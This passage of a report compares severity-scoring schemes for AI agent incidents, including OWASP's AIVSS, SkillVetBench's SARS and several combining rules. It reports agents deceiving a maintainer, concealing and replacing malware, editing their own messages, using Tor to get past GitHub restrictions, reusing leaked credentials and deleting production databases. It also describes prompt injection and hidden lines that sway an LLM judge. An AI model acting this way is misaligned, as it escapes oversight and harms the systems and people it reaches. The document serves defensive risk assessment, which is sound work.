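1. Identify the most serious boundary the agent crossed. Leaving the scope of a task is usually less serious than defeating a technical control, and reaching outside people or systems is more serious still.
2. List what the agent could have done from there, using access it held or had shown it could get.
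3. Remove any harm that a working control would have prevented.
4. Never grade the incident below the harm that occurred.

The table compares this rule with the two extremes. The grades are judgements based on published accounts, except for the first event, which is invented.

| Event | By known harm | By worst imaginable outcome | By boundary and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test agent requests a forbidden file and the software refuses | Low | Critical | Low |
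| GPT-5.6 Sol puts a malicious server on the internet, on a port nobody queries | Low | Critical | Medium or high |
| Mythos 5 tries to trick a maintainer into accepting malicious code | Low | Critical | High |
| Mythos 5's package runs on 15 outside systems | At least medium | Critical | High, or critical if any of them held important credentials |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | At least medium | Critical | Critical until logs show what the agents could reach |

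The rule separates the refused request from the malicious code, which neither extreme does. It is less convincing for the server. If the unusual port counts as a limit on what the agent could reach, real machines were never in danger and "medium" is fair. If the port was a lucky mistake, the rater should ignore it and choose "high". The rule doesn't settle which view is right, so luck can still lower the rating.

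Strictly speaking, the agent's access only let it request that the malicious code be added to the project. But the request came with phishing emails and a fake reviewer, so the project's safety depended on one person seeing through them. An agent that can deceive people can gain access it wasn't given, so the rater should count a human check as a working control only if the person had a fair chance of spotting the deception.

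A written list of permissions also leaves out access that agents find for themselves or get from one another. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and the agent in Australia's Medicare portal ran commands on a server where it had no account. In the UK tests, one agent left its account credentials in public, and agents in later runs found and used them. A rater who examined each run separately would miss what the agents could do together.

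The second step needs a limit, though, because any capable agent might find an unknown flaw in any system, and the rating would again depend on the worst imaginable outcome. It is more defensible to count only the access that the agent used, tried to use or left for others, along with any openings that were within its reach according to the logs.

### Delay and concealment

The UK institute contained its incident within about an hour, but that hour ran from the moment its staff discovered the problem. The tests had begun three days earlier. Published delays often measure different things:

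| Event | Reported delay | What the delay measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | About a week after the attack ended | OpenAI tracing the attack to its own agents |
| An Anthropic model sends a fabricated tip to police in Philadelphia | 72 days | Detection |
| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 84 days | Notification of the victim |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | About four months | Confirmation by Google |

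The Hugging Face figure follows from dates in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source. The other three figures come from TechRadar, where the critic also says that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. A victim notified after 84 days would have six days to save the earliest logs, and one notified after four months would already have lost them.

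Slow detection doesn't always justify a separate increase in the severity grade. Suppose an agent copies 50 customer records a day and nobody notices for 72 days. A rating based on the loss of 3,600 records already reflects the delay, so raising the grade again for slow detection would count the delay twice. With a single false police tip, the delay matters even though the agent did nothing more after sending it, because officers could have acted on the uncorrected tip at any time in those 72 days.

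Legal reporting deadlines may not help much with detection. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a US Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. If that period starts when the supplier discovers an incident, the deadline doesn't apply to incidents the supplier hasn't noticed.

Concealment makes the other answers less reliable. When a GitHub user called the UK agent's code malicious, the agent denied it, replaced the malware with a new version and publicly claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. It also edited its earlier messages. Anyone who believed its explanation would have closed the case with the malware still in place.

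A team that finds such behaviour has good reason to raise its provisional grade, because the agent may have hidden other actions too. It can lower the grade again after checking records that the agent couldn't alter, such as the logs of the systems it contacted. Those logs may be the only useful records. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that ordinary network and identity monitoring may miss unauthorised agent actions, ExecutiveGov reports. In the UK case, however, the institute's monitoring raised an alert because the agent had used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get past GitHub's restrictions.

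## AIVSS: a score made for agents

CVSS has no metric for whether an agent remembers earlier conversations, switches between accounts or can rewrite its own settings. Two agents with the same flaw and the same direct damage get the same base score, even if one clears its memory after each task and the other keeps an attacker's instruction in memory for months. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for these traits.

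AIVSS is still a draft, and version 0.8 appears to be the latest. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the release to 19 March 2026. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (AppSec Adventures, 2025) said version 1.0 was expected in 2026. Like CVSS, AIVSS rates vulnerabilities, not incidents.

### Amplification

AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's abilities multiply the damage a technical flaw can do. OWASP gives the example of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into an ordinary input. A flaw that allows this attack might score 8.0 in a passive reporting tool, but it could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor without asking anyone.

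To measure this effect, the rater scores ten factors. Each gets 0 if the agent lacks it, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as cloud or industrial controls |
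| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions, not actions | Natural language drives plans and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as one user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
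| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching between accounts | Takes on new roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

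The rater adds up the ten values and applies two formulas:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor, rounded to the nearest tenth

The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so the total can't exceed 10.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. OWASP sets the default at 0.97, arguing that many attacks on agents are plain text that anyone can copy and that attackers' own agents can turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit.

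The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. It defaults to 1.00 because controls on agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass.

### Two of OWASP's examples

In one example, an agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session. Someone with an ordinary account then gets the agent to perform privileged actions. The attack works over the network and damages confidentiality, integrity and availability, but only in the system the agent administers. The attack's CVSS score is 8.7, which is high.

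OWASP scores seven of the ten factors at 1, non-determinism and multi-agent at 0.5 each, and self-modification at 0, for a sum of 8.0.

- Gap: 10 − 8.7 = 1.3
- Uplift: 1.3 × 0.80 × 0.97 = 1.009
- AIVSS score: (8.7 + 1.009) × 1.00 = 9.709, or 9.7 (critical)

In the other example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant over many conversations, and the assistant begins to give inaccurate answers without alerting the monitoring software. The attack is difficult and does little direct damage, so the CVSS score is 2.1, much lower than in the first example. The factor sum is 6.5. Language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification get 1 each, autonomy gets 0.5, and the rest get 0.

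- Gap: 10 − 2.1 = 7.9
- Uplift: 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.981
- AIVSS score: (2.1 + 4.981) × 1.00 = 7.081, or 7.1 (high)

More than two-thirds of the second score comes from the uplift. In such cases, OWASP says the team should constrain the agent rather than focus on patching the flaw. The factors show which constraints would lower the score. Removing long-term and session memory lowers persistence from 1 to 0 and the score from 7.1 to 6.3. Also making the agent's decisions fully traceable lowers the score to 5.5. For an engineer, this is the most useful part of AIVSS, because a CVSS score doesn't show that limiting the agent's memory would help.

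The second score also depends on a debatable half-point. The assistant gets 1 for self-modification on the grounds that it updates its own goal during the attack. But the table of factors reserves 1 for an agent that can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code, and gives 0.5 to one that can change only its own prompts or settings. At 0.5, the AIVSS score is 6.7, which moves it into the medium band. In the example of the retained credentials, where the gap is much smaller, the same half-point would change the score by only about 0.06.

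The threat multiplier matters for the same reason. If nobody had published an exploit for the goal manipulation, the multiplier would be 0.50 and the score would fall from 7.1 to 4.7.

### Seven critical flaws instead of three

OWASP works through one example for each of its ten categories of agent risk, all with the default multipliers. The last column shows the scores that OWASP gave almost the same scenarios in version 0.5.

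| Example | CVSS 4.0 | Factor sum | AIVSS 0.8 | AIVSS 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger makes an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Attacker takes over the agent that directs others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Attacker plants code in a library that agents use | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Agent retains administrator credentials | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Fake identity helps to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.3 |
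| One message causes failures in a chain of agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| False data makes an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Insider poisons a public relations agent's database | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| Faulty logs hide what agents did | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |

CVSS rates three of the examples critical, three high, three medium and one low. AIVSS 0.8 rates seven critical and three high. A company that promises to fix every critical flaw within a week would have more than twice as many urgent repairs after switching to AIVSS, although its agents would be as safe as before.

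OWASP says the uplift can significantly reshuffle the order of findings and tells teams to use the AIVSS order, not the CVSS one. But in its own examples, AIVSS only swaps the fake identity with the chain of failures and breaks the tie between the two flaws at 9.4. The main effect is to narrow the range of scores, from 7.3 points under CVSS to 2.9 under AIVSS.

This compression follows from the formula. For an agent with a factor sum of 7.5 and the default multipliers, each CVSS point adds only about 0.27 to the AIVSS score. A flaw that does no damage, entered with a CVSS score of 0, still gets 7.3, and any flaw with a CVSS score of 6.2 or more is critical. AIVSS therefore rates every flaw in such an agent as either high or critical, and a team would need something else to tell a trivial flaw from a serious one.

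#### How the older formula worked

Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score with the factor sum and multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. With this formula, none of the ten examples scored critical, four scored high, five medium and one low.

The averaging formula had the opposite fault, since it could give a very serious flaw too low a score. In one example, attackers planted code in a library and gained complete control of any host that ran it, which scored 9.3 under CVSS. OWASP set the factor sum at 1.0 because it treated this as a conventional software attack that the agent's abilities did little to amplify. Averaging lowered the final score to 5.0, or medium. In version 0.8 the uplift can only raise a CVSS score, so the final score can be lower only if the rater applies a mitigation factor.

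In version 0.8, the factor sum for the same library attack is 6.5 instead of 1.0. Natural language replaced goal-driven planning in the list of ten factors, but both score 0 for this attack, so the whole increase comes from the other nine. Opacity, for example, rose from 0 to 1 because the planted code looks like the legitimate version. That resemblance is a feature of the attack more than of the agent.

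The change suggests that raters haven't settled what the factors measure. They could rate everything the agent can do, or only the traits that matter for a particular flaw. The faulty logs example gets 0 for language and context because the fault is an ordinary coding error. If those agents take instructions in natural language and act on broad signals, a rater who scores everything they can do would enter 1 for both. The score would rise from 8.3 to 9.2, and the flaw would be rated critical.

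#### A survey of contributors

In December 2025 the project asked its contributors to rank the ten categories by severity. They put access control violations first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and by goal and instruction manipulation. The AIVSS examples, however, place goal and instruction manipulation last.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of example. The contributors ranked a whole category, which includes attacks that make an agent steal data, while the worked example scores one mild case, an assistant that gives inaccurate answers. That score is a poor guide to the severity of the category. OWASP calls the survey an external validation signal, but the respondents were contributors to the project. Their average ratings also spanned only 31% of the possible range.

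### Mitigation and the floor

The final AIVSS score can be well below the CVSS score, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor on which the uplift builds. This is because the mitigation factor multiplies the total, including the CVSS part. Strong mitigation caps every score at 6.7 (medium), and partial mitigation caps it at 8.3 (high).

In the table's first example, a stranger makes an agent infect a company's internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4, and the AIVSS score before mitigation is 9.92. Partial mitigation lowers the AIVSS score to 8.2, and strong mitigation lowers it to 6.6. At 6.6, the flaw ranks below the unmitigated flaw in the assistant that gives inaccurate answers.

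This ordering may be right for deciding what to repair first, because an attack that has to get past strong controls is less likely to succeed. To count as strong, controls must be effective, validated and enforceable in real conditions, and where applicable they must "fail closed", which means they block the action if they break. But an attack that gets past them does as much damage as it would have done without them, so a responder who read "medium" during a successful attack would underestimate the possible damage.

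The same control can also lower the score more than once, because version 0.8 has no rule against it. Suppose the company in the retained-credentials example installs software that blocks every action until a person approves it. Autonomy falls from 1 to 0, which reduces the score only from 9.7 to 9.6. If the rater also counts the approval as partial mitigation, the score falls to 8.0 and the flaw is no longer critical. The rater might count the approval a third time, as user interaction in CVSS.

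For a serious flaw, the choice between 1.00, 0.83 and 0.67 thus matters more than any of the ten factors, and the people choosing may have a stake in the result. OWASP proposes that committees use AIVSS scores to help decide how much review an agent needs before release, so a team with a deadline would benefit from calling its controls strong. The default of 1.00 is a partial safeguard because anyone who wants a lower score has to justify it.

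### A city's water supply and an ornamental fountain

Two of the ten factors measure privilege. The tools factor covers how much the agent can reach and change, and the identity factor covers whose permissions it can take on. No factor measures data sensitivity. An agent with read-only access gets 0 for tools whether it reads room bookings or every patient's file. If a leak of either counts as a high loss of confidentiality, nothing else in AIVSS distinguishes the two leaks.

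AIVSS also leaves out what is at stake in the agent's domain, and the water example shows how little the stakes affect the score. Malware on a technician's laptop feeds false readings to the agent that runs a city's water treatment. The agent shuts off the supply and starts an automatic decontamination. In the fuller account in version 0.5, OWASP adds that the decontamination uses excessive chemicals.

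Now suppose the same agent, with the same flaw, runs an ornamental fountain in a park. False readings make it shut off the pumps and add too much cleaner to the basin.

| Input | City water supply | Fountain |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Access to the local network and high privileges | The same |
| Integrity and availability | High loss of both | High loss of both |
| CVSS 4.0 score | 6.9 | 6.9 |
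| Tools | 1, because the agent controls pumps and dosing | 1, for the same reason |
| Autonomy | 1 | 0.5 if the rater considers the fountain non-critical, otherwise 1 |
| Other eight factors | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| AIVSS score | 9.2 (critical) | 9.0 or 9.2 (critical) |

The only input that could change is autonomy, because its definition mentions critical systems. If it does change, the score falls by only 0.2 and the fountain is still rated critical. None of the numbers measure the harm to residents who lose their water or drink water with too many chemicals in it.

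A company can restore some of this by adjusting the CVSS score before it applies the AIVSS formula. An analyst could mark the need for integrity and availability as low for the fountain. For the water supply, the analyst could treat the public supply as a separate system and record foreseeable danger to people.

But the uplift would remove much of the difference. Suppose the adjustment lowered the fountain's CVSS score from 6.9 to 3.9, a low rating. With a factor sum of 7.0, the AIVSS score would still be 8.0. The company would do better to record the stakes separately and read them alongside the score.

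### Whether tool access counts twice

The CVSS part of the score already includes damage to other systems. OWASP tells raters to judge that damage by everything the agent can reach through its tools, delegated tasks and other agents. The tools factor then adds points for the breadth and privilege of the same tools, and the multi-agent factor adds points for the same connections to other agents.

In the first example in the table, the rater uses one fact about the agent three times. The agent can use internal development tools, which is the stated reason for rating the damage to other systems as high in CVSS. This is also why the tools factor gets 1, and the multi-agent factor gets 1 because the agent is connected to other agents in the same development process.

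Double counting doesn't change that score, which would still round to 9.9 with tools at 0 instead of 1, because a CVSS score of 9.4 leaves little room below the maximum of 10. Double counting matters more for a medium flaw. At a CVSS score of 5.0, raising tools from 0 to 1 adds almost half a point, which is enough to move some flaws into the next severity band.

Some overlap may be justified, because CVSS doesn't show how many systems an attacker could reach. The tools factor roughly measures this, with 0.5 for narrow access and 1 for broad access. But it doesn't distinguish between the upper steps of the privilege ladder, since an agent that edits many production systems and one that creates administrator accounts would both get 1.

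The cleanest fix would be to use CVSS to rate how bad the damage to other systems is, and the tools factor to rate only how many systems the agent can reach, so that each fact counts once. The factor's current definition mixes breadth with privilege, so a rater can't apply this fix without departing from the published rules.

### OWASP's own caveats

OWASP tells teams not to average AIVSS scores because they are ordinal. Raters should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical, but should act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 because 6.8 is medium and 7.2 is high.

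This advice is sound for readers of the scores, but the formula is inconsistent with it. The values 0, 0.5 and 1 are also ranks. Nobody has shown that the step from no memory to memory within a session is as large as the step from there to memory across sessions, or that either equals a step in autonomy. Yet the rater averages ten such values. Critics objected to the same kind of arithmetic in CVSS 3.1, but FIRST had at least fitted that formula to experts' judgements. AIVSS weights all its factors equally, with no comparable evidence for doing so.

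Relying on the band boundaries is also hard to justify given the size of the errors, since half a point on one factor is enough to move the goal manipulation example from high to medium. Two careful raters could easily arrive at 6.8 and 7.2 by reading the same table differently.

The weakest constant is the 0.67 for strong mitigation, which OWASP calls a "provisional anchor" that the designers agreed on. The project plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their controls work. Until then, the cap of 6.7 on strongly mitigated flaws reflects a judgement that no control can remove all the risk an agent adds, not a measurement of the remaining risk.

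AIVSS scores run from 0 to 10 and use the same severity labels and cutoffs as CVSS, but OWASP says the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. A dashboard that ranks an agent with an AIVSS score of 9.2 above a web server with a CVSS score of 8.8 would therefore be misleading. A company that runs both could show the agent's CVSS score next to the server's and put the AIVSS score in a separate column.

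The project and its industry and academic partners are also drafting an SSVC decision tree for agents. The project intends for teams to rate a flaw with AIVSS and then use the tree to choose an action. The tree could include a direct question about domain stakes, as CISA's does. The water supply and the fountain would then lead to different actions despite nearly equal scores.

### What became of data sensitivity and decision criticality

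Some accounts describe a version of AIVSS that did consider these factors. Precize's *AIVSS Scoring System for OWASP* lists data sensitivity, decision criticality, model robustness and ethical implications among its metrics, and mentions a multiplier for more complex models. TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025) also lists decision criticality. Both attribute these metrics to version 0.5, which TrustThink dates to 30 July 2025.

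The formula in version 0.5 uses none of them, only the CVSS score, the ten factors and the threat multiplier. The two descriptions probably come from an earlier draft, or from material about one that stayed online after the project changed its approach.

Version 0.5 included a plan that would have brought the missing considerations, data sensitivity and domain stakes, back through CVSS. In a section on future use, OWASP proposed replacing the base score with one adjusted to the organisation, so that an agent with very sensitive data would have a high confidentiality requirement. It called safety paramount for agents that control physical systems and wanted reports to show whether a flaw could hurt people and how hard recovery would be.

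The scoring method in version 0.8 keeps only one part of the plan, the link between exploit maturity and the threat multiplier. OWASP still says in the list of roles that a system's owners help to inform the "Environmental Metrics", but the formula doesn't use those metrics.

Leaving them out lets outsiders rate an agent product without knowing what data each customer gives it, just as vendors publish CVSS base scores. But the customer then has to add the missing information, and version 0.8 doesn't explain how.

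### SkillVetBench and its five dimensions

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller scoring system that keeps data sensitivity in the formula. It rates "skills", packages of instructions, often with scripts, that people download to give an agent new abilities. Anyone can upload a skill to a public marketplace, and a malicious one may hide its attack in ordinary English that a conventional malware scanner does not check.

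Their Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) has five dimensions, each from 0 to 3.

| Dimension | 0 | 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fidelity risk | Users' text can't change what the skill does | Users' text goes straight into its instructions | 2 |
| Data gravity | Public data | Health records, private keys or payment details | 1.5 |
| Action irreversibility | Read-only | Deletions, payments and sent messages | 1.5 |
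| Blast radius | One user's own resources | Outside systems and third parties | 2 |
| Chain amplification | No extra danger when combined with other skills | Lets an attacker steal data, spread or stay in the system | 2 |

The rater multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results and divides by 2.7, which gives a score from 0 to 10. In one example, a skill searches a mailbox and deletes messages that match a user's request. It gets 3 for instruction fidelity risk, 2 for data gravity, 3 for irreversibility, 1 for blast radius and 2 for chain amplification. The weighted sum is 19.5, so the score is 7.2, which is rated high.

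The score would be 7.8 if the mailbox held health records (data gravity 3) and 6.1, or medium, if it held only public notices (data gravity 0). Data sensitivity can therefore change the band, although it accounts for at most 1.7 of the 10 points. SARS also handles the fountain better than AIVSS does, though it still has no dimension for injury. A rater might give the city's water supply 3 for blast radius and the fountain 1, which would separate their scores by about 1.5 points.

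Hossain and colleagues chose the weights by judgement and reduced those for data gravity and irreversibility because both overlap with impact in CVSS. To check whether the weights mattered, they recalculated the scores for two cases with equal weights. One score moved from 6.65 to 6.59 and the other stayed at 8.0. They also report SARS and CVSS side by side instead of merging them, so a reader can see when the two differ. With AIVSS, a reader can see such a difference only if the rater also publishes the CVSS score and the factors.

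#### Why data exposure scored only 1.84

A language model, rather than a human analyst, reads a skill's instructions, scripts and settings but never runs the skill. It then assigns the five SARS values and chooses the CVSS 4.0 metrics, except for attack vector and attack complexity, which are always set to "network" and "low". A standard calculator turns the metrics into a CVSS score.

The team used 78 skills that earlier work had confirmed as malicious and 22 harmless ones. Skills in the data exposure category averaged 1.84 on CVSS, a low rating, and supply chain attacks averaged 2.30. Memory poisoning had the highest average, 4.54. The SARS score for data exposure, calculated from the average values of the five dimensions, is about 5.1, or medium.

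Hossain and colleagues conclude that CVSS misses attacks whose harm lies in written instructions. That may be partly true, since CVSS has no metric for how easily someone can hijack a prompt, but it does have one for lost confidentiality. Even in version 3.1, a remote attack that discloses a system's secrets scores 7.5 if it needs no account or help from a user. An average of 1.84 suggests that the model often recorded little or no loss, so the low scores may be due more to the model's ratings than to CVSS itself.

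The average could also hide a wide spread. If three skills out of four scored 0 and the fourth scored 7.4, the mean would be 1.85, although no skill would have a score close to that. And CVSS describes software flaws that someone might exploit, whereas a malicious skill is itself the attack, so the rater has to imagine a flaw to score.

Either scale can give the higher rating. On the project's public leaderboard, which held 1,299 evaluations on 24 May 2026, CVSS rated 164 skills high or critical and SARS rated 48. A skill that controls a Windows desktop got 10.0 on CVSS and 8.0 on SARS. Its CVSS metrics mark it as already being exploited by attackers, which a model that only reads the files cannot confirm.

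#### How far the judge can be trusted

The results depend more on the choice of model than on the choice of weights. Four models evaluated the labelled skills, and the share they flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%. The average SARS score was 1.74 with Mixtral-8x7B and 5.06 with Qwen2.5-32B. These are older open models, and results may vary less between current ones, but a SARS score is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

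Hossain and colleagues report that their system caught all 78 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 22 harmless ones. However, their comparison with other tools gives it a precision of 0.96, which would mean about three false alarms. They calculate that even with no false alarms on so few harmless skills, the true false alarm rate could be up to about 15%.

Because the judge reads a skill's text to score it, the author of a malicious skill can also try to influence the score. For example, the author could add a line to the instructions saying that a security team has already approved the skill. The paper acknowledges this risk and recommends combining several judges and running suspicious skills in an isolated environment, where the effects of a hidden instruction may become visible.

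## Combining the criteria: the same incidents under several schemes

The SkillVetBench team changed the weights in its score and found that two results hardly moved. Changing the rule that combines the ratings has a much larger effect. Suppose a team rates an agent's privileges, the data it can reach and the stakes of its field from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), and gives it 4, 1 and 1. The agent is critical if the team takes the worst rating and medium if it takes the average. The team could also count how many ratings are serious, or replace the numbers with a fixed series of questions.

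### Taking the worst rating

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) has teams score a declared incident's impact from 1 to 4 in each of five dimensions and use the highest score as the severity. An incident that scores 2 for functional impact and 4 for data impact is critical, whatever the other scores are.

This rule involves no arithmetic on ranks, and a mild rating can't cancel out a severe one. It also works early in an investigation, because one confirmed fact is enough to justify a high grade.

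Its weakness shows when an organisation rates what its agents could do. Suppose a hospital rates 20 agents for privilege, data and domain. Twelve take part in treatment and get 4 for domain. Five others read patients' files and get 4 for data, and one more administers the mail system and gets 4 for privilege. The other two answer questions about parking and the canteen menu and get lower ratings. Eighteen of the 20 agents are therefore critical, so the label doesn't help the hospital decide which one to examine first.

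OWASP's guide partly avoids this problem because its scores are based on the harm an incident caused, and few incidents cause the worst possible loss in any dimension. The problem returns on the first day of an investigation, when a team has few logs and has to score what might have happened.

### Taking a weighted average

PointGuard AI, a company that sells security software for AI systems, publishes severity scores for incidents in the news. Its own scheme, the *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, takes a weighted average of five metrics, each scored from 0 to 10. The table shows the weights and the scores for two similar accidents.

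| Metric | Weight | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality of the assets and data | 25% | 6 | 9 |
| Propagation to other systems | 20% | 5 | 7 |
| Exploitability | 15% | 7 | 7 |
| Supply chain, or dependence on third parties | 15% | 6 | 7 |
| Business impact so far | 25% | 4 | 9 |
| Total | | 5.5 | 8.0 |

The Replit scores come from PointGuard AI's *DELETE Happens*. In the other accident, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was working in a test environment when it found an access token meant for managing web domains and used it to delete the live data. PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes* adds that the same command destroyed the backups stored on the same volume. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports that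 PocketOS needed more than two days and a three-month-old backup to recover, and permanently lost some recent data.

The index puts the two deletions in a sensible order, and about half of the gap between their scores comes from business impact. But the same weights can underrate a catastrophe. Suppose a small company writes its own payment agent, which mistakenly sends the company's entire cash reserve to an account abroad. The bank can't recover the money, and the company closes. A rater could give criticality and business impact 10 each, exploitability 2, and propagation and supply chain 0. The total is 2.5 + 2.5 + 0.3, or 5.3. The Replit deletion scores slightly higher, even though Lemkin got his data back.

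Some of the metrics also have little to do with the harm done. If Lemkin had written the agent himself and it had deleted the same records, the supply chain metric could have been 0 and the total 0.9 points lower. Exploitability is 7 for both accidents, although nobody exploited anything. PointGuard AI says its index favours observed evidence over hypothetical outcomes. But it scores the PocketOS incident 7 for propagation because similar agents could fail in the same way, even though PocketOS was the only customer affected.

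PointGuard AI also gave 6.6 to an incident in which Microsoft's Copilot processed confidential emails despite the protections applied to them. Averaging the metrics can rank this incident above a deleted database if it scores higher on enough of them. A company that wants to use the index could add a floor, so that an incident scoring 9 or 10 for business impact is never rated below high.

### Counting the serious factors

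BigID's *How Do I Customize Agent Risk Definitions?* offers a counting rule. BigID sells data security software, and the rule is its own. It rates agents before anything has gone wrong, and an agent is high risk if it meets at least two of these criteria:

- It reads, writes or moves regulated data, credentials or other secrets.
- It has elevated permissions or a broad-access account.
- It calls outside systems, including other companies' AI models.
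- It acts without human review.

BigID's example is an agent that reads health records and calls an outside language model. It can't change anything, but it is high risk because the call could send the records outside the organisation. Counting traits suits this kind of danger because it comes from a combination of traits that might each be acceptable alone.

The rule has a gap below the high tier. Suppose a hospital's agent reads patients' files with ordinary permissions, calls no outside systems, and shows every result to a nurse before anyone acts on it. It meets only one criterion, so the count doesn't make it high risk. But it doesn't fit the lower tiers either, because BigID's medium tier is for agents that use non-regulated data and its low tier is for agents that read non-sensitive information.

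Counting criteria also doesn't measure how far an agent exceeds each one. An agent that can read a single customer's address and an agent that can read a million medical files both meet the data criterion once. The EU's test for major financial incidents has the same weakness, though its exception for malicious access reduces it. A company that uses BigID's rule could make a similar exception for agents that can pay out money or change a patient's treatment.

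### Asking questions in order

With an ordered scheme, a team checks the most important fact first and stops once it can assign a rating. The SSVC tree works this way for vulnerabilities. For incidents, Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* defines four levels that a team can check from the top.

| Level | What has happened | Response time | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
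| P0, critical | An agent has harmed people or systems, or is doing so | Under 1 hour | Unauthorised payments, a breach of personal data |
| P1, high | An agent has bypassed a policy and could cause harm | Under 4 hours | A successful prompt injection, a kill switch that fails |
| P2, medium | An agent behaves unusually, with no confirmed harm | Under 24 hours | Unexpected tool calls, gaps in the audit log |
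| P3, low | A setting is wrong, with no effect on users | Under a week | A misconfigured rule |

This table requires no arithmetic, so a tired responder can still use it. But the first question sets no minimum amount for unauthorised payments, so an agent that buys a $12 stapler without permission is at P0. If a thief hijacks an agent that has full access to the payroll and staff stop it before it does anything, the incident is only at P1. The table may also rate log gaps too low. A missing hour in the audit log is P2 because nobody has confirmed any harm, but the missing entries may be the ones that would confirm it.

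Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security company Cyera, also rank incidents by impact, with weak access controls at the bottom (59 incidents), exposed data and secrets in the middle (22), and real-world damage at the top (137). These add up to 218, fewer than the 344 cases the study counts as verified, so the numbers are only a rough guide. The ranking depends on the kind of harm, not its size. A $4,200 bill from a coding agent stuck in a loop is in the top category, while a Sears chatbot's exposure of 3.7 million customer records is in the middle.

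Some guides define severity levels mainly by example. The security company Tenable rates a confirmed leak of credentials or a full theft of personal data as critical, and a partial leak or an attempted prompt injection as high. But its examples for customers' own rules list "leakage of credentials" as critical and "access key leakage" as high. An access key is a credential, so two customers could follow these examples and rate the same leak differently.

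The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, leaves more to each organisation. It tells teams to sort incidents by severity, how far the damage could spread, regulatory exposure and the effect on customers or patients, and to write severity criteria into a separate playbook for each type of incident. A sample playbook for poisoned training data gives a severity of 75 and an impact of 60 without explaining either number. Because both were set before any incident, a team can use them to help decide which alert to open first, but not to describe what a particular attack did.

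### A finance agent under four rules

In this invented example, a company gives a finance agent more access in four stages. At each stage, it rates privilege, data and domain stakes from 1 to 4 and tries all four ways of combining the ratings.

- Worst: the highest rating sets the band.
- Average: medium starts at 1.5, high at 2.5 and critical at 3.5.
- Count: the company counts ratings of 3 or 4. None is low, one is medium, two is high and three is critical.
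- Questions: can the agent release money without approval (critical)? If not, can it change payment records (high)? If not, can it read private data (medium)? If not, it is low.

| What the agent can do | Privilege, data, domain | Worst | Average | Count | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read exchange rates and a public company register | 1, 1, 1 | Low | Low (1.0) | Low (0) | Low |
| Also read vendors' contracts and bank details | 2, 3, 1 | High | Medium (2.0) | Medium (1) | Medium |
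| Also edit bank details, while an accountant releases payments | 3, 3, 3 | High | High (3.0) | Critical (3) | High |
| Also release payments of up to $2 million alone | 4, 3, 4 | Critical | Critical (3.7) | Critical (3) | Critical |

When the agent gains access to contracts and bank details, the data rating rises from 1 to 3. That change alone moves the incident to a different band under every rule, and the rule that takes the worst rating moves it two bands.

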